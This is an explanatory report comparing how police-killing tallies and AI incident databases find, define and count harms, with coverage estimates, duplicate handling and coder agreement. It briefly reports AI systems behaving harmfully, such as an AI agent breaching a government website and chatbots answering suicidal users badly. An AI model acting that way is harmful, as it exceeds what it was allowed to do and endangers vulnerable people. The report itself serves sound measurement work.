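The survey found almost no homicides beyond those in the news, but it nearly doubled the count of accidental deaths. Local papers usually report a police shooting, but they may not report it when a man collapses in handcuffs from a heart condition. News coverage of AI harms is probably uneven in a similar way, since it includes fatal crashes but misses harms from private conversations.

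The news search found 267 of the 268 known homicides first, but that does not mean it covered 99.6% of all homicides. A killing that no journalist covered and no agency reported would be missing from both figures, and nearly 30% of the police agencies surveyed did not respond.

Agencies also made mistakes when they did respond. They denied 62 of the deaths found in open sources, but 56 of those turned out to belong in the count. In the preliminary results, the most common reason for a denial was that the agency had no record of the person. Some agencies said the person had been in another agency's custody, and others did not accept that a suicide or a crash during a police chase should count. If the bureau had relied on agencies alone, it could have missed many of these deaths.

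The news search also had errors, and comparing it with agency reports was useful partly because each exposed mistakes in the other. Twelve of the 388 deaths the search found did not belong in the count, and in two possible cases from the preliminary results, both the police and the medical examiner or coroner said the person was still alive. Of 131 additional deaths that agencies reported, 83 did not qualify, mostly because they had happened in a jail or prison, fell outside the three months or were already on the list.

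Banks and colleagues estimated 1,900 arrest-related deaths a year by taking the deaths that the search had found from June 2015 to May 2016 and assuming that agencies would have added another 12%, as they had in the three summer months. They did this before they had results from a sample of agencies where the search had found no deaths. The bureau had not designed that sample to represent the whole country, so it could not say how many deaths the thousands of other agencies might have added. The 1,900 is therefore a reasonable working figure, but perhaps a low one.

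### Why the new method was not adopted

Money was an obstacle, along with the Justice Department's legal argument and its wish to spare states extra work. The statistics bureau's final report on the pilot called the approach "resource-intensive".

According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, the statistics bureau spent more than $4 million collecting data about deaths in custody, including the redesign, between fiscal years 2014 and 2017. But the contractor that built the search software owned it, so the grants bureau would have needed to buy its own and pay statisticians to reconcile the results with states' reports. Its deputy director said the bureau could not afford such a system. She planned to have staff occasionally check public sources by hand instead, and acknowledged that they were "not experts" in collecting crime data.

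Cost may explain why the department did not copy the whole system, but officials could have checked the states' reports against the independent tallies from the beginning. Those tallies were free and already listed nearly all the known homicides.

### How complete is Mapping Police Violence?

Mapping Police Violence's *U.S. Police Violence in 2025* (2026) counted 1,383 people killed by police in 2024 and 1,314 in 2025. This 5% fall was the first since 2019. The project says its database captures 92% of all police killings since 2013.

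Mapping Police Violence derived that figure from a single year. It recorded 1,104 killings between June 2015 and May 2016, which is 92% of the roughly 1,200 in a government estimate it cites for the same period. The 1,200 appears to come from the redesign study, which classified 64% of its three-month sample as homicides. Applying that share to the annual estimate of 1,900 gives 1,216, which would lower the coverage to 91%.

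The calculation compares two totals without checking whether they contain the same people. Mapping Police Violence includes killings by federal officers and by off-duty officers acting privately, and the government estimate excludes both. Those extra cases raise the project's total and make its coverage look more complete. More importantly, the government estimate also relied heavily on news reports, so a killing that never became public would probably be missing from both totals. Even if 92% was right for that year, it may not hold for every year since 2013.

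In 2015 Mapping Police Violence put its coverage at 90–98%, as quoted in FlowingData's *Police violence incident data* (2015), by comparing its list with what it called the most liberal estimates of 1,200 to 1,300 killings a year. That estimate had a different basis from the newer figure of 92%, so the similar result is weak support for it. The list probably includes the great majority of police killings, but nobody has shown that the share is 92%.

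The yearly totals also change after publication. Axios' *New data show deadly police encounters hit decade-high in 2024* (2025) gave the project's first total for 2024 as 1,365, 18 fewer than the current total. The project expects the 2025 figure to rise too, since some killings come to light only weeks or months later. Comparing the first published total for each year gives a fall of 3.7%, smaller than the reported 5%.

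Davis Vanguard's *Mapping Police Violence* (2026), published in January, contradicts the Campaign Zero figures used here by calling 2025 the deadliest year since 2013. Two websites use the name Mapping Police Violence, which may explain the conflict.

### Dependence on local news and a few organisations

Campaign Zero calls local journalism the foundation of its project and says it records every "publicized" killing, so its count depends on news coverage, which can be very thin. In the redesign study, 18% of the possible deaths appeared in only one of the articles reviewers read. If the one newspaper or station that covered such a death had closed, the search would have missed it. A fall in the count could therefore reflect fewer reporters as well as fewer killings.

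News reports are a particularly poor guide to deaths from force that police did not expect to be fatal. Many states either do not track these deaths or treat the information as private. According to PBS, Associated Press reporters in several states went county by county, phoning coroners and sending requests for lists of names. Few organisations can do that every year.

The tallies are also easy to shut down. The Guardian stopped after 2016. The Post won a Pulitzer Prize in 2016 for its work on police shootings, as Perri notes in *Post partnership tracking police shootings continues*, and kept counting for ten years. It stopped updating the database in 2025, according to Kiowa County Press' *Fatal police violence may have declined for the first time in years*. Truthout's *US Police Killed Someone Every 6.5 Hours on Average in 2024* (2025) links the decision to the growing right-wing influence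 of the paper's owner, Jeff Bezos, but offers no direct evidence that he was responsible.

Mapping Police Violence continues, and the data on its website was updated on 15 November 2026. But it had used both Fatal Encounters and the Post to find and check cases, so it lost one of those sources when the Post's list ended. A government program can also end, as the arrest-related deaths program did, but a newspaper has no legal duty to keep counting.

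### The objection that the tallies leave out context

Some critics welcomed the end of Fatal Force. The Spectator Australia's *The Washington Post ends toxic narrative that cops are hunting black men* (2025) argues that the database encouraged readers to blame every death on racism because it presented deaths without their circumstances, did not mention weapons and did not separate justified force from misconduct.

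The first two complaints are wrong. The Post's data include what the person was armed with, whether they fired, pointed a weapon or attacked someone, and whether they were fleeing. They also cover signs of mental illness and whether a body camera may have recorded the shooting. Readers can select only cases where the person was unarmed, or exclude everyone who shot at police.

The third complaint is correct, but the limit it describes is sensible. Prosecutors and courts can take years to decide whether an officer acted lawfully. A tally that included only deaths they had ruled on would omit recent deaths and any that officials were reluctant to investigate.

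The article argues more convincingly that a count of deaths cannot by itself prove racial bias, because areas with more crime have more police and therefore more encounters that might turn violent. Mapping Police Violence agrees that its data lack information about encounters in which nobody died. It still draws the opposite conclusion, citing research suggesting that police records can hide bias in the decision to stop someone, and a list of deaths can't settle the disagreement.

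Adding more context would not necessarily make the tallies more neutral, because much of that context comes from the police. Mapping Police Violence repeats a warning from Fatal Encounters that its descriptions generally give "only one version of the story", since reporters seldom interview the dead person's family or friends. The Post's two-source rule offers limited protection, because two newspapers that report that a man pointed a gun may both be relying on a statement from the department whose officer shot him.

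## How AI incident databases find their cases

The main AI incident databases draw on news reports, as the police tallies do, but they differ in who looks for the stories and who decides which to record.

In the AI Incident Database, people do both. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, uses language models to sort the day's news. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is edited by hand and has a looser scope. The Agent Incident Registry, which appeared in September 2026, covers AI agents, which are systems that can take actions such as running code or sending emails.

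| Database | Where cases come from | Who decides | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions, mostly news articles | Two editors | Incident numbers up to 1618 (July 2026) |
| OECD monitor | An automatic news feed | Language models | About 18,935 incidents and hazards (November 2026) |
| AIAAIC | Public submissions and public sources | Human editors | 905 incidents (May 2024) |
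| Agent Incident Registry | Security advisories, research, news and other databases | One curator and one reviewer | 487 records (September 2026) |

### The AI Incident Database depends on one editor

According to the AI Incident Database, the people who assembled its first entries began with known cases and searched Google for more. They read the promising links on the first three pages of results and left out cases that were hypothetical, academic or harmless.

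Anyone can now submit a report. When Mengesha and colleagues counted in 2026, the database had received 5,866 submissions and held 1,460 incidents, or about four submissions per incident. Of the submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and the rest were anonymous. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read. Some also set up keyword alerts or use translation tools to look for cases in other languages.

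The AI Incident Database relies heavily on one of its 123 contributors. Its *About* page credits the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 3,336 reports, about 57% of the total, and with 902 new incidents. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that in May 2024 he had submitted 149 of the 657 incidents, or 23%. Between that count and the one on the *About* page, the database gained about 800 incidents and Atherton's total rose by about 750, so he now submits nearly all the new cases.

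A dedicated editor probably finds more incidents than occasional volunteers would and applies the rules more consistently, but the count then depends on what the editor chooses to look into. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes how reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo led him to read the local coverage and work backwards through older stories. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 came from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people.

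Atherton warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs. The same applies to the total. The database had added 108 incidents in the three months to January 2026, so the later figure was 37% higher, but some of the newly added incidents were years old.

The AI Incident Database is stricter about what it accepts as an incident than about how it finds cases. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, an AI system that helped cause it, harm or a near miss, and at least one source that supports the essential facts. Before creating a record, the editor searches existing ones for the same names, places and systems. Editors should add later articles, lawsuits or official investigations to the existing incident. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator investigates months later,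 the database should still show one incident.

This reduces accidental duplicates, but some overlap is deliberate. The guide allows one record for a disinformation campaign and another for a single video within it.

### The OECD monitor counts news stories

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an almost entirely automatic process. Event Registry, a commercial service, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those that seem to describe the same event. The monitor takes the groups tagged with AI topics, about 1,000 a day.

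A small language model processes a summary of each group of articles and discards groups that look irrelevant. A larger model then labels the rest as incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) or unrelated. Next, the models label each article separately, and the group takes the most common label, so a group of three articles is labelled a hazard if two of them are. Finally, the software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model checks whether the new group belongs with any of them.

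The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* adds entries far faster than human editors can. Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 entries in it, made up of 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. By 12 November 2026 it listed about 18,935, up from about 17,991 roughly six weeks earlier. At that pace, it adds about as many entries in a week as the AI Incident Database added between May and July.

But some events appear more than once. The monitor collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that the monitor will probably count later articles as separate events. Coverage of a serious harm often lasts much longer, as families sue, regulators investigate and journalists write about the wider problem.

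In November 2026, for instance, Australia's prime minister announced an AI regulator in response to the June breach of a government website by an OpenAI agent. The monitor listed the announcement as an incident dated 10 November. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, it would have counted as a response to the June incident. Anyone counting the monitor's entries by month would put the June breach in November, and would count it twice if an earlier entry already covered it.

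The monitor also includes stories that describe no particular event. One of its incidents is a survey finding that employers had asked 19.1% of US workers replaced by AI to come back, and one of its hazards is a forecast that Germany might lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years. The summary of another entry, about cybercrime in Hyderabad, mentions significant financial fraud, but the model's explanation for labelling it a hazard is that no harm has occurred. The monitor publishes these explanations, so readers can at least spot such mistakes.

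Duplicates and articles about a general problem, rather than a specific case, can greatly distort a count. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for chatbot conversations about self-harm and found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an apparent rise of nearly tenfold. After they removed the duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The AI Incident Database, with about a tenth as many entries as the monitor, had 12 matches for 2025. Six described individual people, twice as many as in the monitor, three described safety tests, and three were composite stories about many users. The comparison is rough because the researchers had to filter the monitor's entries before downloading them and may have excluded some cases. Simply counting entries is also misleading, because two of the composite stories accounted for nearly all of the estimated 10,014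 to 110,025 harms in the 12 matches.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm, because so many harms go unreported. That is plausible for inappropriate replies in private conversations, but less so for rare harms that attract heavy coverage. The monitor's 77 entries, for example, are not a reliable minimum for the number of people who died.

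The monitor is more useful as a record of what the media report, and its website calls it an "automated media discourse monitor". An OECD paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, uses it this way, sorting the reports into 14 themes and tracking which get a growing share of coverage.

### Two databases with different sources

Like the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC lets anyone submit a case and reviews it before publication. It was the larger of the two in May 2024, when Agarwal and Nene counted 905 incidents in it, but it also accepts controversies. Their sample includes a complaint that Adobe had trained an image generator on competitors' pictures, and an episode in which ChatGPT produced gibberish. Nearly 47% of its cases were listed under the United States alone. AIAAIC does not publish its contributors' details, so outsiders can't check whether it also depends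 on a few people.

*The Agent Incident Registry* relies less on the press. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including software vulnerability notices, companies' disclosures, academic demonstrations and court records, and found 602 candidate records. They compared identifiers, quotations, dates and titles to find possible duplicates, and a curator checked every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records, each with a working source and a quotation that supports it.

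The registry handles duplicates carefully, but its contents still depend on who chooses to publish. Of its 487 records, 184 (38%) involve actual harm to someone. Most of the others are weaknesses that researchers found and disclosed, or attacks they carried out as demonstrations. Only five of the 285 records of these two kinds involve actual harm.

A single prolific researcher can change how harmful AI agents appear in a database, even if the agents behave the same. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself took the action, 24% involved actual harm. One independent security research site supplied 75 of these records, none of which involved actual harm. When Kumar and colleagues removed them, the figure rose to 31%.

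Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate how often agents fail or to rank companies, because "counts track who publishes". A company that conscientiously publishes its weaknesses will have more records than one that does not. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how the registry collects and classifies cases.

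### What pooling three databases fixes

Researchers can combine databases to get more cases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* took its 1,331 incidents involving children from three databases: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. A researcher who used only the AI Incident Database would have had less than 4% of the cases.

When they pooled the data, the researchers also removed duplicates and speculative claims that weren't based on an actual event. They kept only entries with enough detail to identify the type of harm and what had gone wrong. These checks address some of the monitor's worst problems. But related events may still have separate entries, and one product can account for many entries, so the study treats its figures as counts of reported incidents rather than of distinct failures.

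The pooled collection is unbalanced, with 86% of it coming from the OECD monitor. All three databases rely mainly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reports, so they are likely to miss harm to a child in a country with little English-language coverage. A fourth database built from the same kinds of sources would probably miss it too.

The databases also take cases from one another. By May 2024 AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the AI Incident Database's incidents, and Kumar and colleagues included existing incident databases among their sources. As with the police tallies, a case that appears in two places may have been found only once.

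### What editors do when the facts are missing

A database entry about a real event can lack most of the facts a researcher would want. Paeth and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found unavoidable uncertainty about causes, the extent of harm and technical details.

The editors can't get some of the missing facts, such as which version of a model a company was running. Other facts no longer exist, because the company kept poor logs or someone destroyed them. Even with complete records, the cause can be uncertain, since identifying it depends on whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. For this reason, Paeth and colleagues expect gaps to remain even if the law requires companies to report.

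Missing technical details can also make it impossible to separate cases. For example, one entry covers a US regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents, and reports of this kind often group crashes without enough information to tell them apart.

The database's editors handle uncertainty mainly through careful wording. Atherton and McGregor describe the database as a record of public allegations, which its editors do not independently judge. Editors add "reportedly" or "allegedly" to a title when the facts are in dispute. If they can't establish when the harm occurred, they may use the date of a lawsuit or investigation, then the date of the first public report and, as a last resort, the date of the article. They should explain an unusual choice in a note. They must not guess which company made a system from its style or popularity, so counts by company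 will miss cases where the source does not identify the developer.

Some outside researchers have added more detailed labels. One scheme that Paeth and colleagues describe marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential" and keeps the passage that supports it, so a later editor can revise the label. The scheme covered only 188 incidents when they described it. Another scheme distinguishes visible harm, such as an injury, from intangible harm, such as discrimination. It is often hard to tell whether intangible harm happened or merely could have.

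People also disagree about how to apply such labels. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced the disagreement but did not end it, partly because annotators bring different cultural and personal experience. In the study of incidents involving children, two researchers labelled the cases independently. On a test sample, their agreement about what had gone wrong scored 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the study presents its findings on that question as provisional. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes a language-model tool that assigns labels and gives a reason for each, but still gets some wrong.

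Severity is even harder to judge, and Agarwal and Nene found that neither AIAAIC nor the AI Incident Database held enough information to do so reliably. A total doesn't reflect any of these doubts, because it counts a disputed allegation and a court-confirmed harm equally.

### Why news worked better for police killings

Mapping Police Violence combines a daily automated news search with two rounds of human checking. The OECD monitor also searches daily, but it uses language models instead of people to assess what it finds. The AI Incident Database has careful human readers, but most of its contributors do not search systematically. Combining daily searches with human checking looks feasible, since the OECD monitor adds only about 22 entries a day. A small team could check those for duplicates and trend stories, although it would not recover cases that the models had already rejected.

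Most AI harms leave much less evidence than a death does, a bigger problem that better editing would not solve. When police kill someone, they normally file a police report, and there is normally a death certificate and usually a local news story. Someone whom an algorithm wrongly rejects for a job may have no document that mentions AI, and the public records requests that Fatal Encounters used generally do not cover a private company's files.

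Some AI harms leave records. A robotaxi crash may lead to a regulator's investigation, and a lawyer who cites invented cases may appear in a judge's published order. Of the 148 incidents added to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026, 19 involved errors in court filings, journalism and other formal records, and 18 involved vehicles, robots and other physical systems. Only five involved employment, pricing or profiling. These figures partly reflect what the editor was working on, but they are also consistent with databases mostly finding harms that somebody has already documented.

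Atherton's work on Kosovo suggests that more of these documented cases remain to be found. He looked for incidents that local journalists had reported but that had received little or no attention abroad. Similarly, when Bureau of Justice Statistics staff began searching for arrest-related deaths themselves in 2009, the recorded number rose. A search like Atherton's in other countries would probably make AI harms appear to increase there too, even if only the search effort had changed.

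## What counts as an AI incident, and as one incident

The total in an AI incident database depends on what its editors count and how hard they search. People disagree about which harms qualify, how much the AI must have contributed, whether to include near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), and whether to count events, victims, systems or news stories.

### Three definitions

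The AI Incident Database counts alleged events that harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment, if an AI system was "implicated". The OECD's definition, set out in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), covers any event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms. If the harm has not happened but plausibly could, the OECD calls the event a hazard.

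*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) defines an "incident" as an event that caused real-world harm or could have done so. This is a working definition for a study of systems such as chatbots, and Wei and Heim do not suggest that it is ready for practical use.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD | Wei and Heim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to | People, property or the environment | Health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment | People, property, the environment, rights, infrastructure or the public interest |
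| Role of the AI | Without it, the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way | It led to the harm, directly or indirectly | It caused or nearly caused the harm |
| Near misses | Incidents, if something outside the system prevented the harm | Hazards | Incidents |
| Unit | A specific event or traceable episode | An event, a circumstance or a series of events | An event |

The lists of harms differ less than they appear to. Perset and Aranda count psychological harm as harm to health, and financial loss as harm to property. The AI Incident Database's guide also includes both, along with damage to reputations, civil liberties and political institutions.

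The definitions differ more on how serious a harm must be. Atherton and McGregor tell the database's editors to leave out ordinary inconvenience. An invented legal citation counts if a lawyer files it in court, but usually not if someone catches it in a private draft. Thousands of complaints that a chatbot is offline do not count unless the outage has a serious effect, such as interrupting emergency care. The OECD's definition has no explicit minimum, though it has a separate category for serious incidents. Laws that require companies to report incidents generally set a higher threshold.

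The definitions also differ on whether to count harm that occurs while a company is building a system. Perset and Aranda give the example of training a model on proprietary material, which could infringe copyright before anyone uses the model. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to record an event merely because someone collected data to train AI. Agarwal and Nene concluded that three of the six entries they examined in AIAAIC, the database that also accepts controversies, might not qualify as incidents, depending on the definition. Two of the three were about companies training models on other people's work.

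The AI Incident Database uses a "but-for" test to decide whether an AI system contributed to a harm. A harm fails the test if it probably would have happened in much the same way without the system. The AI doesn't have to be the only or main cause. A scam that uses a deepfake passes even if the software worked as designed. A leak of staff data from a company's AI project fails if ordinary weak access controls caused it, rather than any AI component.

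Near misses are hard to define. In one of the guide's examples, a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, and this counts as a near miss. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, the event usually doesn't count, because a built-in safeguard worked. Excluding such events keeps routine successes out of the database but also loses information about how often the safeguards were needed.

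The OECD classifies near misses as hazards, along with risks that have not yet led to any event. Mengesha and colleagues counted the entries in the OECD's monitor and found that including hazards raised the total by 58%, but not all of those hazards were near misses.

Sources often don't show whether harm occurred. In one set of labels published by the AI Incident Database, 41 of 100 incidents involved harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear, so the number of harmful incidents could have been anywhere from 41 to 85. Finding out what happened in the 44 unclear incidents could change the count more than deciding whether to include the 15 near misses.

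### Three cases

We can compare the definitions by applying them to a suicide after long chatbot use, a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition match, and a biased credit model that nobody has complained about. The answers below are inferences from the definitions, not rulings by the people who wrote them.

| Case | AI Incident Database | OECD | Wei and Heim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide after long chatbot use | Incident, if a source alleges that the chatbot played an important part | Incident, if the chatbot contributed even indirectly | Incident, if the chatbot helped cause the death |
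| Wrongful arrest after a facial recognition match | Incident | Incident | Incident, though their study covers only general-purpose AI |
| Biased credit model, no complaints | Issue, until someone identifies the decisions or people affected | Incident if it has already violated rights or caused financial harm, otherwise a hazard | Incident for each harmful refusal, though again outside their study |

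The suicide is hard to classify because the chatbot may not have caused it. The person may have been depressed long before using the chatbot, and nobody can know what would have happened without it. The AI Incident Database records allegations, so its editors can include a death that a family blames on a chatbot, but its total is then a count of alleged cases.

Suppose instead that the user survives. If a friend intervened at the last moment, the event could be a near miss under the database's rules. If the chatbot persuaded the user to call a crisis line, the event would probably not count, because the safeguard worked. Under the OECD's definition, either event could still be an incident if the earlier conversations had damaged the user's mental health.

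The wrongful arrest is the easiest case because it has an identifiable victim, a date and an obvious harm. The software contributed to the arrest even though an officer decided to make it. If police clear the person before making an arrest, the investigation may still count as an incident under the database's guide, which includes consequential investigations of identifiable people.

The three definitions differ most on the credit model. Applicants who are wrongly refused a loan are worse off whether or not they complain, and none of the definitions requires a complaint. But the AI Incident Database's rules treat a statistical disparity as an "issue" rather than an incident if nobody can identify the events behind it. If a researcher later obtained the lender's records and found the rejected applicants, the issue could become an incident, even though the harm would be the same.

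AIAAIC's definition, as Agarwal and Nene quote it, is even narrower on this point because it requires an event "that becomes public". Under this definition, a harm that stays secret is not an incident, so its absence from the database doesn't count as a gap. Estimating a database's coverage requires a definition that includes unreported harms.

### Events, victims, systems and stories

People who agree on what an incident is can still get very different totals from the same records. One example is Mengesha and colleagues' searches for conversations in which a US user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot responded badly.

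The researchers gave a language model the title, description and other basic details of each entry in the AI Incident Database. They used it to check whether the entry involved the right kinds of conversation and harm, and to estimate the minimum and maximum number of harms it represented. They then added up the estimates for the matching entries. The table also gives their results from the OECD monitor, before and after they removed duplicates and general stories.

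| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AI Incident Database: entries about individual people | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| AI Incident Database: estimated harms | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | About 5,000 to 55,000 times |
| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 | Nearly 10 times |
| OECD monitor: individual cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
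| OECD monitor: harms in those cases | 1 | 4 | 4 times |

The two databases agree most closely on individual cases, which tripled in both, but the numbers are so small that this may be a coincidence. Mengesha and colleagues' procedure rules out drawing a trend from a database with fewer than three matches in either year, and the AI Incident Database had only two for 2024.

Two general stories are behind the enormous range for 2025. One was based on an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote various harms, including suicide. Users who show signs of suicidal thoughts can still get good replies, and the assessment covered characters rather than conversations. The range therefore probably combines different things, and it is a poor estimate of how many conversations went wrong.

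The harmful replies in the three safety-test entries are evidence of a danger, but no user in distress received them. The database's current guide, dated October 2026, normally excludes both failures that occur only in testing and general claims that editors can't connect to particular events. Editors applying it strictly might keep only the six entries about individuals.

The AI Incident Database says it accepts or rejects reports using a growing set of rules, because people have never agreed on a clear definition of AI. Some of the difference between an old total and a new one may therefore come from changes to the rules.

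A search for investment scams that used deepfakes gave a result similar to that of the self-harm search. Mengesha and colleagues found that matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 13 in 2024 to 21 in 2025, while the upper estimate of the number of victims rose from 1,101 to 970,166.

Their search for wrongful arrests after facial recognition found six entries for 2022 and six for 2024. The 2022 entries represented six arrests, while those for 2024 represented between 15 and 71. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, had documented two such arrests in each of those years. (The paper sets out to compare 2024 with 2025 but gives results for 2022 and 2024, so the years may be wrong.)

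Another option is to count systems. If one credit model wrongly rejects 5,000 people, there are 5,000 victims but perhaps only one fault to fix. In the AI Incident Database, "variants" are separate events that involve the same system, similar causes and similar harms. An editor can link such an event to a known incident, or open a new one if combining them would hide important differences, so the number of incidents depends partly on the editor's judgement.

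The OECD's wording allows for a "series of events", and Perset and Aranda note that small incidents can add up to a serious one, so the 5,000 refusals could reasonably be counted as one serious incident or 5,000 lesser ones. An engineer would learn more from the number of distinct faults, while someone planning compensation would need the number of people affected. The number of news stories is the least useful count for either purpose.

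### Three names for deaths involving police

Police data avoid some of these problems, because each death involves one person and there are no near misses to classify. But the total still depends on which deaths qualify.

The Bureau of Justice Statistics, for example, estimated that there were 1,900 arrest-related deaths in the year to May 2016, including roughly 1,200 law enforcement homicides. Someone could cite either number as the official estimate of deaths involving police that year, and the two would differ by about 700 even if neither count missed a case.

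"Justifiable homicide", the category used in the FBI's file, is narrower still. *Arrest-Related Deaths Program Assessment* (Banks, Couzens and colleagues, 2015) explains that the file does not distinguish police killings not classified as justifiable from other homicides. George Floyd's death was an arrest-related death and a law enforcement homicide, but it was not a justifiable homicide, because a jury found it to be murder. The FBI's total would therefore undercount police killings even if every agency reported.

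Many agencies did not report. Over the eight years studied, the FBI's file contained an estimated 46% of law enforcement homicides, about 430 of 930 a year. Missing reports probably explain most of that gap, and the narrower definition some of it. The total alone does not show how much is due to each.

Two sources can also have similar totals but contain different cases. The Arrest-Related Deaths program recorded 49% of the homicides and the FBI recorded 46%, but 28% were in neither source. So only about 23% were in both, and each source missed roughly half the cases in the other.

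Before making this comparison, Banks and colleagues limited both sources to killings by state and local officers. Anyone comparing AI databases also needs to make sure they cover the same kinds of events. Comparing all the AI Incident Database's entries with only the OECD monitor's incidents, for instance, would count near misses from the first but not the second.

### Broad and narrow definitions

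The best argument for a broad definition is that people can narrow a list later but can't easily recover cases that nobody recorded. If a database had accepted only deaths and injuries, nobody could now use it to see how biased credit decisions had changed over the past five years. Near misses can also give warning before anyone is hurt. Paeth and colleagues cite an early entry in the AI Incident Database about Uber's self-driving cars running red lights.

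A broad definition can also include harms to a whole society. Paeth and colleagues describe a database entry about YouTube, whose recommendations reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election. It is unclear whether this harmed any individual viewer, but the database includes such cases because the effect on political debate may still matter.

The drawback is that editors must make many more difficult judgements, and the total becomes harder to interpret. A rise might come from more deaths, more minor mistakes or more articles about what could go wrong. Critics can also use the weakest entries to dismiss the strong ones.

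Narrow definitions work better for tracking trends, because people are more likely to agree that someone died than that a recommendation system damaged public debate, and deaths are more likely to leave records. But a narrow count measures only the harm it covers. If chatbot-related suicides fell while wrongful credit refusals rose, a database limited to deaths would show an improvement.

The OECD tries to accommodate both approaches by letting each jurisdiction choose which incidents and hazards to address. This makes the definition easier for governments to accept, but two countries could use it and still publish totals that aren't comparable.

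On balance, a broad definition is better for deciding what to record, and a narrow one is better for making claims about trends. One database can serve both purposes if its editors label each case in enough detail.

### Recording widely and publishing several totals

Fatal Encounters had a wide scope and let users filter its records. An AI database could similarly include any credible report of harm, near miss or danger, with separate labels for the harm, how the AI contributed, how many people were affected and which system was involved. It would also need a label for general stories, so that readers don't mistake them for individual cases.

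For the self-harm search, the AI Incident Database could then report 12 matching entries for 2025, nine after removing safety tests, and six about individual people. The estimate of 10,014 to 110,025 harms would appear separately, with an explanation of where it came from. Readers could choose the figure that fit their question and see how much the answer depended on that choice.

Some of the necessary labels exist. The scheme that separates visible from intangible harm, developed by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also labels how imminent each harm is. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reduces 88 possible items of information from four existing schemes to 29, of which seven are mandatory. It also lists the possible links between an AI system and an incident.

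Agarwal and Nene found that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC had only six fields in common: an identification number, a title, a description, a date, and the system's developer and deployer. They share no separate field for the type of harm, the AI's role, near misses or the number of victims, so anyone combining the two databases would have to work these out from the descriptions and the original sources.

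Labelling also takes a lot of work. According to the AI Incident Database, two CSET annotators classify each incident independently, and colleagues then review the results and check a random selection. When Paeth and colleagues wrote about the scheme, it covered 214 of more than 750 incidents.

Publishing several totals would let a company quote the lowest and a campaigner the highest. Choosing the main figure before the data come in, and keeping the same definition from year to year, would make this selective quoting harder.

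### Whether coders agree

The compromise works only if different people give the same case the same labels. Researchers often test this with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that people will sometimes agree by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people agree on 80 of 100 cases and would have agreed on 50 by chance. Their kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means they did no better than chance.

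Mengesha and colleagues tested their language model against people on two questions. Three people labelled incidents for a question about injuries involving autonomous vehicles, and four labelled incidents for a question about chatbots. They judged whether each incident involved the right subject, such as the right kind of vehicle or conversation, and whether it involved the right kind of harm. An incident counted only if it met both criteria. The table gives the average kappa for pairs of people and for the model paired with each person.

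| Decision | Vehicles: two people | Vehicles: model and person | Chatbots: two people | Chatbots: model and person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right subject | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Right kind of harm | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Whether the incident counts | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

People agreed fairly well about the kind of harm but less well about the subject, especially for chatbots. This may be because news stories often leave out details such as where a user lived or what they wanted from the conversation. For vehicles, people agreed less on the final decision than on either of its two parts, probably because disagreeing about either one could change the result.

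The model agreed with people on the final decision slightly more than they agreed with one another. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to label thousands of cases cheaply, but the evidence is weak. Mengesha and colleagues tested one model, once, with very few people. One person's decisions matched the model's perfectly on the chatbot question, and they suspect that the model's labels may have leaked to that person. The model was also much worse than people at judging the kind of harm in the vehicle cases, which the score for the final decision does not show.

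People can also agree and still be wrong, since they may all be relying on the same misleading article. The people in the test also estimated how many harms each incident represented, but the paper gives kappa scores only for whether incidents matched, so it provides no evidence that different people would have reached a range like 10,014 to 110,025.

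## What AI companies must report and what they choose to disclose

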